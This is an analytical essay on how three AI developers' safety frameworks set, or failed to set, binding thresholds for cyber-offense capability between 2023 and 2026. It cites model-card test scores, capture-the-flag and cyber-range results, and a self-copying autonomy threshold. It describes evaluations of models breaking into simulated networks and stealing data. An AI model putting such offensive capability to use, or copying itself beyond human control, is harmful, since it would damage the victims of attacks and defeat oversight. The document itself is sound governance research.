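# How AI developers' safety frameworks have treated cyber offense, 2023 to 2026, and why binding thresholds came late

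## What a safety framework does, and what makes a threshold binding

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea. The policies deal with harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, set the bar at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to many people. Most of the policies cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and cyber offense, which means using a model to find and exploit software flaws, break into systems or run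 attacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from October of that year, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, at which the company would have to strengthen its protections. It set no threshold for hacking, which it only listed for further investigation. This is puzzling because language models could already do some hacking. METR describes models with an emerging ability to solve security challenges and to exploit flaws in websites, open-source software and networks. It is harder to establish whether hacking was the first dangerous skill to appear, since OpenAI also found that its o1-preview model could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, but it appeared early enough that the missing threshold needs explaining.

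Of the three leading developers, only Anthropic lacked a cyber threshold, and it still had none in July 2026. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four rows, two on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI systems and one on automated research. Google DeepMind named cybersecurity as one of four risk domains in its first framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented that May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. From the start, it planned tests that would give warning before a model reached a danger level. OpenAI had a cyber scale with consequences for release from December 2023. It first treated a model as High, the level at which its present policy requires special safeguards before release, more than two years later, in February 2026.

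### What a model can add to a cyberattack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages, often called a "kill chain". The attacker first gathers information about the target, then gets in, perhaps by sending a deceptive email that persuades an employee to give up a password or by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. Once inside, the attacker often has only an ordinary user's rights, and so tries to gain an administrator's and to move to other machines without being noticed. In the final stage, the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack, such as copying secrets, locking files for ransom or disabling equipment. Failure at one stage can stop the whole attack, so the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advises companies in its report on cyber risk to look for bottlenecks, the stages that defeat most would-be attackers and where a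 model's help would matter most.

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. Many exploits use publicly known flaws that the victim has failed to patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so even a diligent victim has no patch to install. Nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major sign of danger.

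Developers care more about uplift, the extra ability an attacker gains from a model compared with the tools already available, than about what the model knows. A model that explains an attack found in any textbook gives almost no uplift. The Forum's members worry mainly about two kinds of large uplift. A model could enable a person with little training to carry out a sophisticated attack, or it could run every stage of an attack by itself, so that the number of attacks no longer depends on how many skilled people are available. The frameworks generally address highly skilled, well-resourced groups less thoroughly, although the Forum concedes that these groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

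Testers often use capture-the-flag tests to find out what a model can do. They place the model in a sealed-off computer environment with a planted weakness, and it succeeds if it obtains a hidden piece of data, the flag. The score is easy to read but harder to relate to real attacks. Testers tell the model exactly what to go after, whereas real attackers have to work that out themselves, and the solutions may have been in the model's training data. Scores are also hard to compare across companies because developers equip their models with different tools. A test on a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, is closer to a real intrusion, though typically nobody is defending the network. Measuring uplift directly requires a controlled trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with, for example, a search engine.

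Most of these skills are dual use, meaning they can serve both harmless and harmful ends. For example, someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it.

### From threat model to release

Anthropic's 2024 policy describes nearly every step of the procedure. It starts with a threat model, which sets out who might use a model to do what harm, and how. Anthropic asked its staff to map the most likely and most damaging combinations of attacker, pathway and missing skill, and to argue that they had left out no substantial danger. For cyber, the Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from past disasters, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 or the destructive 2017 malware NotPetya, and then specifying the attacker, the flaw, the stages and the likely damage.

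The developer derives a capability level from the threat model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its version, the Critical Capability Level (CCL), as the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to cause severe harm along one of the foreseeable paths. Anthropic's level for weapons in 2024 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy them. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger. They could also use the risk itself, which would be the right quantity if anyone could estimate it reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that it has become the most common choice.

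Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing, which it defined as a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If it was, Anthropic ran the full tests on versions of the model without its trained refusals, since an attacker might get around those or steal the model. Testers also had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and to forecast how far results might improve before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind allows for such improvement with alert thresholds, set low enough to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

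Someone has to decide what the results mean, and at Anthropic this fell to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They based their decision on a written report and, if they chose to deploy, first shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

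A model that has reached the level needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards make misuse harder through trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because someone who steals them can remove the refusals. Anthropic calls each graded set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and its weapons threshold called for ASL-3, one step above the baseline. The ASL-3 security standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state program aimed specifically at Anthropic. The company expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security or closely related tasks.

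A model is released only after its safeguards have passed their own assessment. Anthropic also specified what it would do if they failed. It could use stopgaps, such as blocking certain responses, if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete weights it could not protect, and it would pause the training of any equally capable model until it met the security standard. It expected to need the harsher measures rarely.

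### Four tests of a binding threshold

A company can carry out the first half of this procedure with great care, and publish everything it finds, without having promised to do anything about the results. A capability that the company names, tests and reports on in this way has watch-list status. A binding threshold is a stated level that, once reached, obliges the developer to add safeguards or to hold back release or development. Four questions help to tell them apart:

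1. Has the developer stated a level of ability?
2. Must it respond when a model reaches that level?
3. Does the response hold back release or development?
4. Who decides that a model has reached the level, and who may change the rule?

Frameworks differ in how precisely they state a threshold level. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber, as METR quotes it, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's cyber level is uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale", which leaves far more to the assessor's judgment. Even the more concrete definitions use words like "significant" and "meaningful", which the Frontier Model Forum admits its members have no common definition for.

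Google DeepMind's alert thresholds impose a partial duty to respond. When a model reaches one, the company must assess how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response plan. Most plans will center on safeguards, but a plan need not add new ones. If the company judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert.

A commitment to halt deployment or development is the most demanding part of a safety framework, and not every developer makes one. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and also during development if the model reaches the higher Critical level. Google DeepMind may release a model past its cyber level to outside users only after an internal review finds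 the remaining risk acceptable, but it can use the model internally and develop it further without waiting for those deployment safeguards.

All three companies' policies look weakest on who decides, since the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it is dangerous. The rules are somewhat hard to change. Anthropic required its board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, and publication before a change took effect. But a footnote let it lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI has a comparable clause, but it must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Anthropic loosened its own promise much further in 2026, when it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious industry-wide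 recommendations that it cannot commit to following alone.

The companies all wrote their frameworks by choice, and Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, though disclosure laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 now back some of the frameworks. "Binding" therefore means only that a company that ignores a threshold must either break a rule it has published or publicly change that rule.

Two invented examples show how much "binding" still means in this modest sense. One developer commits to withholding any model that, working alone, can take over a simulated, fully updated company network in three of ten attempts. It will release the model only after outside testers have spent a month trying and failing to get such help from the version with safeguards. A safety committee reads the scores, and only the board may change the rule, with thirty days' public notice. A second developer writes that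 the ability to break into well-defended networks could pose serious risks, and that it will test for this ability, consult experts, publish notable results and consider whether stronger safeguards are needed.

Now each developer trains a model that succeeds in six attempts out of ten. For the developer with the rule, that score is above the stated level, so it must add protections and delay the launch until testers have failed to break them. Even if its executives are convinced that the model is harmless, the committee decides how to interpret the score, and the only way around the rule is to ask the board to amend a public document. The developer with the watch-list entry publishes its score, consults its experts and considers what to do. Because the entry sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard, the launch date stands unless someone chooses to move it, and nobody needs permission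 to go ahead.

The second developer might still hold its model back. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development where its policy does not require it to. The rule could also protect less well than the watch-list entry if three in ten is the wrong number or the simulated network is too unlike a real one. But the watch-list entry contains no promise that outsiders could hold the company to. Published comparisons can obscure this difference. The Frontier Model Forum's table of members' cyber thresholds put Anthropic's watch-list entry in the same column as OpenAI's High and Critical, whereas METR identified Anthropic as the only company still treating cyber as a matter for investigation.

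## The first frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024

In version 1.0 of its safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic named cyber alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a kind of misuse that could cause a catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also covered cyber, but the three companies differed in how precisely they defined the danger and in what they promised to do about it.

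### Anthropic's general misuse threshold

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI safety levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, or if access to it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It could increase that risk by spreading abilities to more people, lowering costs or making new methods of attack possible. A model also counted as ASL-3 if extra training could bring it to that level for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

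A model that made catastrophic hacking much easier would have met this definition, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what such a model would be able to do. For both CBRN and cyber, it planned to define a threat model, then a capability level, then a test. It started with biological weapons, in consultation with biosecurity experts, and expected to work with cyber experts "in the near future". It also warned that people disagreed about every stage, including which threats were realistic and how much added risk should matter.

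Anthropic's safeguards also covered cyber. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, the company would have world-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it in at least CBRN and cybersecurity, which it expected to take many dozens of hours per subject. It also allowed for giving a small group of vetted users abilities that it withheld from everyone else. This was an early form of what developers now call trusted access, although Anthropic's example came from cancer research.

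Hacking ability could also bring a model to ASL-3 through the test for self-copying. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human specialist two to eight hours. One was to break into a web service by SQL injection (entering database commands where a program expects ordinary input), another was to write a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine), and a third was to steal access keys by setting up a convincing copy of Anthropic's own service. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. A model that could do only these three tasks would have required ASL-3 safeguards. However, Anthropic expected to replace the tasks and had chosen them as steps toward a model surviving on its own, so they were a poor measure of what a human attacker could do with the model's help.

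Reaching ASL-3 had strict consequences. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models before it could protect them. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered a test before ASL-3 security was ready, training would stop while staff analyzed the risk. If they found the test too cautious, the company could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the danger level, training would not resume until the security was in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances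 so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic expected to substantially loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. It also refused to count other companies' language models when measuring how much risk its own model added, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. These terms were stricter than those of the October 2024 version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards after a rival had crossed a threshold without such safeguards.

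### A numerical boundary for Claude 3

The missing cyber level appeared six months later in the *Claude 3 Model Card*, which Anthropic published with a new family of models in March 2024. Anthropic tested a version of Opus, the largest model in the family, that refused fewer requests, using six classes of expert task. In some, the model received the code of a program containing an advanced flaw, which the testers had sometimes disguised, and had to locate the flaw and describe it correctly. In others, it had to write a working exploit.

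To reach the ASL-3 threshold for cyber, Opus had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of the six classes. Security researchers reading the transcripts also had to judge that it showed a professional researcher's intuition about finding and exploiting flaws.

Opus scored 30 percent on one of the flaw-finding tasks. Anthropic's expert advisers judged that this fell short, because the model had needed substantial hints and the task assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tests without hints and tended to try generic exploits, but with detailed hints it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic conceded that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures, so the result showed what Opus could do with the methods of early 2024 and did not set a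 firm limit on what an attacker might later do with it.

For biology, a model crossed the early-warning line if people without expert knowledge answered advanced weapons-related questions more than 25 percent more accurately with its help than with Google alone, or if its own score on one of two question sets rose 25 percent over the previous model's. Experts reviewed a model after it had crossed. For cyber, the experts' verdict was part of the threshold, so a passing score did not count until they agreed that it was worrying. There were decent reasons for this, as the hints given to Opus illustrate, but it meant that the cyber threshold depended more on judgment than one would guess from its numbers.

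Even so, from March 2024 Anthropic had something close to a binding cyber threshold. It had stated a level, and under its policy a model that reached that level could not go forward without ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold was weak because the cyber numbers were in a model card. The board had to approve changes to the policy, but nothing in the policy obliged the company to use the same numbers for the next model.

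Outside reviewers noticed the gap between the two documents almost immediately. In *Responsible Scaling*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) praised Anthropic's commitment to pause and urged other companies to copy it. But they found the misuse threshold too vague to verify, since experts could easily disagree about whether an increase in risk was "significant". They also wanted separate thresholds for cyber and biological misuse, because a significant increase in risk might look very different in each and would almost certainly call for different safeguards. The Claude 3 tests did set separate boundaries, but the reviewers objected that Anthropic had not tied them to any amount of harm to society. They suggested following other dangerous industries, where regulators cap the yearly probability of accidents that kill a thousand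 people or more, with one in ten thousand the most tolerant limit they found.

That would be a better foundation in principle, but nobody in 2024 could have turned a score on six classes of hacking task into a yearly probability of catastrophe. The reviewers also proposed a more modest work plan, in which a company would publish its assessment of the most important domains by a fixed date and name others that needed further scrutiny. Anthropic's cyber entry that October was much like the second half of this plan, since it named cyber as a domain needing further scrutiny, but it set no deadline.

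### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI took the opposite approach and defined its cyber levels before it had tests for them. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, cybersecurity was one of four tracked categories, with CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category had the same four levels of risk. For cyber they were, in slightly simplified form:

- Low: the model gives attackers meaningful help only with work that involves no programming, such as translation or picking out confidential information, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack itself.
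- Medium: the model makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they need to turn a known exploit into an attack, move through a network or stay undetected.
- High: with suitable tools and no human help, the model can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets, or it can carry out an entire operation when someone gives it a detailed strategy.
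- Critical: with no human help, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI explained its reasons for each threshold. It left finding flaws out of the lowest level because it thought the harm came from building an exploit and using it. It based the High level on scarcity. Anyone can buy weaker exploits cheaply, so a model that supplies them removes no real obstacle, but an exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner is rare, and attackers of many skill levels could use it. At the Critical level, a single person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. The company called all its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

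OpenAI attached simpler consequences to its risk levels than Anthropic did. It scored each model before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations. It could deploy a model only if the score after mitigation was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. OpenAI could therefore release a model with High hacking ability once refusals, monitoring or a restriction to trusted users had reduced the remaining risk to Medium. If a model scored High before mitigation, OpenAI also had to tighten its security against theft of the model.

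These rules applied to forecasts as well as to finished models. OpenAI illustrated this with an example in which staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach Critical for cyber within six months. Work on that model stops until there are safeguards that will keep the risk at High or below. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision and didn't have to wait for the company's Safety Advisory Group, but the board could reverse the decision.

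None of the scores that followed triggered the cyber rule. In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model's cyber risk Low. Given ten attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-4o solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. It often started with a sensible strategy but failed to try another when the first did not work.

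In December, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) again rated cyber risk Low. The model, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, solved 46 percent of the high-school challenges and 13 percent at each of the higher levels. An earlier version, o1-preview, had done somewhat better, at 50, 25 and 16 percent, largely because it followed instructions more reliably. OpenAI had changed the set of challenges since August and allowed twelve attempts and twice as many rounds of tool use, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over GPT-4o came from the model. The card rated o1 Medium for both CBRN and persuasion, which helps explain why cyber did not seem the most urgent category in 2024.

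The Low ratings deserve some caution because the tests did not measure what the levels described. A Medium rating depended on how much time a model saved an attacker, but the reported cyber scores came from a model solving puzzles on its own. OpenAI published no score at which o1 would have been rated Medium. It treated test results as indicators for its Safety Advisory Group to interpret. It also described the results as a lower bound, since longer runs, different prompts or further training might reveal abilities its testers had missed.

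In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* again rated the model Low for cyber and Medium for the other three categories. In February, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rated a tool for long research tasks Medium in all four, which still permitted release. Two months later OpenAI replaced the Beta with a second version, and the first models released under it did not reach High for cyber either, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. The Beta's cyber rule was binding in that it set a level at which release would be held. But no model came close enough to that level to make OpenAI choose between the rule and a launch, so the rule is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done under pressure.

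### Google DeepMind's two levels

In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) set two critical capability levels for cyber. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with weak security. People with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but the company was concerned that automation would make them cheaper and allow them on a larger scale. A model would reach the enablement level if it allowed an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. Severe attacks on important targets took expertise at every stage of the kill chain, and the company was concerned that a model could supply that expertise.

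Google DeepMind's autonomy level looks considerably easier to reach than OpenAI's High, which required success against well-defended targets. A model that could break into thousands of small firms with outdated software, but nothing else, might have reached the autonomy level while remaining at Medium on OpenAI's scale.

Google DeepMind promised less about what it would do after a warning. It aimed to run its early-warning tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and to write a response plan when a model passed one. If suitable safeguards were not ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. That alternative is reasonable if the original test was crude, but it meant that a warning did not automatically pause deployment or development. The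 company committed more firmly to the goal that models should not reach a critical level without appropriate security, and that models at that level should not be deployed without appropriate protection against misuse.

Google DeepMind had not yet decided which grade of security or misuse protection either cyber level required. It had drawn up five grades of security, from standard industry practice to hardware and software that would keep even its own staff away from the weights. The highest of its four grades of misuse protection would prevent access to the dangerous ability altogether and was an unsolved research problem. Dragan and colleagues added that a plan should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks, and that stronger measures might slow innovation and make models less widely available. They believed the dangers were beyond existing models' capabilities and aimed to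 have the framework fully working by early 2025, so for most of its first year it was closer to a pilot than to a rule in force.

The four tests of a binding threshold show where each company's early commitment on cyber was firm and where it was not:

| Test | Anthropic, with the Claude 3 boundary | OpenAI, Beta | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stated level? | General misuse level in the policy; cyber numbers in the model card | Yes, four cyber levels | Yes, two cyber levels |
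| Must the company respond? | Yes, with ASL-3 safeguards | Yes, with tighter security and mitigations from High upward | Yes, with a response plan; safeguards not yet chosen |
| Does the response hold back release or development? | Both, until the safeguards are ready | Release above Medium and development above High, after mitigation | Either one, or additional protocols instead |
| Who decides, and who may change the rule? | The company, with expert advisers; the board approves policy changes | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | No named decision-maker; the company revises the framework periodically |

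In the spring of 2024, Anthropic had the most concrete cyber test of the three companies and the strictest consequences for failing it. That is surprising because in October it moved cyber to a watch list, giving up a threshold it had already used once.

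## October 2024: Anthropic lists cyber operations for further investigation

In version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic removed both routes by which hacking ability could have brought a model under stricter safeguards. It narrowed the general misuse threshold to CBRN weapons and turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and preparation but does not by itself require safeguards. Anthropic made cyber operations the only item on a new list of capabilities that might need more than the baseline ASL-2 safeguards but for which it could not yet state a threshold. It left persuasion, which OpenAI was already tracking, off the list because it thought persuasion was too poorly understood.

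### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic defined the capability as being able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic did not mean the examples to be exhaustive, but the words "sophisticated" and "destructive" make it doubtful that the definition covered the large numbers of simple attacks that concerned Google DeepMind.

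Anthropic promised to consult cyber experts about how models could help both attackers and defenders. It would run tests, either before or after release, and document any "salient" results alongside its formal reports on the other capabilities. In a footnote, it said it hoped to publish updates about every six months. It said it would consider giving users different levels of access, or releasing models with advanced cyber abilities in stages, but it did not commit to either.

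Anthropic set much stricter terms for the other two capabilities in the same document:

| | Cyber operations | CBRN weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level that triggers a response | None | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up AI scaling |
| How to judge it | Expert advice and specialized tests | Compare what attackers with funding and up to a year could do with the model and with the online resources of 2023 | Representative research tasks, or about two years' growth in effective compute within one year |
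| Safeguards required | None beyond ASL-2 | ASL-3 for both deployment and security | At least ASL-3 security |
| Timing of tests | Before or after release | Before the decision to release | Before the decision to release |
| If Anthropic cannot rule the capability out | No stated consequence | Act as though the model has it | Act as though the model has it |

Anthropic had a rule about what to do when it was unsure whether a model had reached the weapons threshold, but it had no such rule for cyber. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was "currently uncertain" whether the risk from helping attackers was large enough to count as catastrophic,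 and it released that model under ASL-2. The two doubts were different, since for weapons Anthropic was unsure what the model could do, and for cyber it was unsure how much harm would follow.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Anthropic's policy gave two reasons for listing cyber operations for further investigation. The exact threshold and the safeguards to go with it were "not clear at present", and by the time models had the capability, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defenses against weapons to improve at the same pace. In the Claude 3.7 card, it added that it was unsure whether cyber harm would be catastrophic.

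These documents give weaker support for difficulty of measurement as the reason cyber in particular had no threshold. In the change log for version 2.0, Anthropic judged the science of evaluation too immature to fix the safety margin between a test and a real danger, but it was writing about all its thresholds. It also admitted in a footnote that it did not know how to choose a specific threshold for weapons, and it relied on a confidential list of worrying capabilities. It set a weapons threshold anyway, so uncertainty about where to draw the line cannot fully explain the missing cyber threshold.

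Anthropic explained the downgrade of its self-copying threshold more fully. It wrote that it had adopted the original to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the abilities in question did not call for ASL-3. The new checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place, and it would publish an update and test for more dangerous abilities. In one test for the checkpoint, a model had to solve more than half of 42 hard software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23 percent.

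The checkpoint could not stop a release, but it stated a level and required the company to prepare. Anthropic could have written one for cyber but didn't. Its account of the most notable changes does not mention cyber, so readers had to compare the two versions to learn that catastrophic hacking no longer triggered anything.

Critics of the 2024 revision have inferred a commercial motive, because Anthropic had replaced prespecified tests with a written case that the chief executive helps to judge, and a chief executive has an interest in releasing models. That is a fair complaint about the policy, but it does little to explain why cyber operations were listed only for further investigation, since it applies equally to weapons, which kept a threshold. A better argument is that Anthropic sells coding ability. In its 2025 system cards, the company attributed gains in hacking largely to general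 improvements in coding, so a cyber threshold was probably more likely than a weapons threshold to delay a profitable model. I think this argument is plausible but unproven, because it rests on incentives and not on anything Anthropic wrote about its decision.

### The spring 2025 revisions

Anthropic revised the policy twice the following spring without changing the cyber entry. In version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. It also split its AI research threshold in two. It described the resulting list as its current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks and said it might identify more.

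Version 2.1 also changed when Anthropic would review its list of thresholds. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to update the list to account for additional risks if a model reached the autonomy checkpoint. Version 2.1 removed this requirement, and Anthropic instead committed to reconsidering the whole list whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards.

That occasion arrived within two months, when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, was then in force. Its only listed change was to exclude more kinds of insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic may have reconsidered cyber internally, but the cyber operations entry did not change. The new commitment also required less in its detailed wording than the change log suggested. Anthropic had to add thresholds only for capabilities that the upgraded safeguards would be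 too weak to handle. If Anthropic thought ASL-3 was enough for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, it did not have to write a cyber threshold.

Applying ASL-3 because of weapons risks only partly covered cyber risks. The stronger protection against theft covered the whole model, whatever a thief wanted it for. But the deployment standard required Anthropic to withstand persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which for Claude Opus 4 was help with weapons.

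### The cyber tests of 2025

Anthropic reported its cyber tests in the system cards published with its models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used capture-the-flag challenges, many of them custom-made so that the answers could not have been in the training data. The security firm Irregular has said that it was the "expert partners" mentioned in that card and that it designed, implemented and analyzed the tests. With up to 30 attempts at each challenge, the model solved 13 of 23 easy ones and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for its predecessor.

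The model solved none of the four custom challenges that required it to attack several networked machines unaided. But when Anthropic gave it a harness, a set of attack tools with expert knowledge built in, it stole all the target data in two of three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* described the model as still behind human experts and as struggling with network attacks, "at least without a little help", which a capable attacker could supply.

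Anthropic did not give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the hardest cyber challenges. It had decided to run those only if a model solved medium challenges in attacking networks, exploiting remote servers and at least one other category, or if experts judged that the model significantly helped unsophisticated attackers. Claude Opus 4 appears to have met the first condition three months later, solving at least one medium challenge in each required category. It was also the first Claude model to complete a network challenge without assistance. It solved 3 of the 14 hard challenges Anthropic gave it. The US and British governments' AI institutes also tested the model for cyber risks before release.

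Anthropic was able to write a trigger for cyber and seems to have followed it. The trigger led only to further tests because, as Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its policy "does not stipulate a formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any ASL level". Anthropic still used the ASL labels for two informal levels. A model at "ASL-3" could substantially help unskilled attackers or let elite ones run many more operations. A model at "ASL-4" could, for example, let a state with few resources operate like the world's most advanced hacking groups. These descriptions are about as precise as the weapons threshold, but Anthropic attached no safeguards to them.

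In the card, Anthropic gave a threshold for each biological and autonomy test, though some of these were subjective, but for each cyber test it gave a rationale and a score but no threshold. It concluded that the models did not show catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, without specifying what result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* called this a "crucial period for cybersecurity and AI", with models approaching human-level offense in some scenarios. Yet the company did less cyber testing for its next release, Claude Opus 4.1, in August. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* repeated that cyber had no formal threshold and continued, "As such, we only ran a subset of our evaluations". Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, against 16 for Claude Opus 4. The model was a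 small upgrade, and Anthropic also cut back its weapons and autonomy tests, skipping human trials and expert red-teaming, but it gave the lack of a threshold as its reason only for cyber. The card also described the aim of testing as confirming that the model was well below the ASL-4 thresholds for weapons, autonomy and cyber, even though it said that cyber had no formal threshold.

Testing was more extensive again in September. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* the company restated that its policy defined no cyber threshold and set out three dangers it was watching for:

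- more high-consequence attacks by groups with little skill or money
- far more attacks of lower consequence, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized firms
- more frequent or more damaging operations by the most advanced groups, including states

This was broader than the policy's definition, since it plainly covered simple attacks in large numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80 percent of 37 Cybench challenges, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic dropped the expert harness from its cyber ranges, and the model still stole critical data from a simulated 30-machine network on which every earlier Claude model had failed. But it failed on five other ranges and solved almost none of the expert-level problems in a private set of 23. Anthropic took these failures as evidence of a critical gap in the model's ability to run an attack from start to finish mostly by itself. It concluded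 that current models could not substantially increase the number or scale of cyber catastrophes, but warned that this might change quickly.

Anthropic ran largely the same kinds of tests on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. The model scored 89 percent on Cybench with one attempt per challenge, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in a later Anthropic card. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's formal determination that the model did not cross the next threshold for either AI research or weapons. The determination did not cover cyber because cyber had no threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, reported that keeping the model at ASL-3 had been a "non-trivial decision" and that Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4 in autonomy and CBRN. Approaching a threshold had given the company a reason to prepare safeguards in advance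 in those two areas.

The Cybench scores are not directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the selection of challenges and the number of attempts. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 challenges in February with repeated attempts, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well with one attempt. Anthropic did not base its threat model on these public challenges, so the improvement on its private challenges and cyber ranges is better evidence that the models were getting closer to the abilities it had listed.

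### Was a watch list a reasonable instrument?

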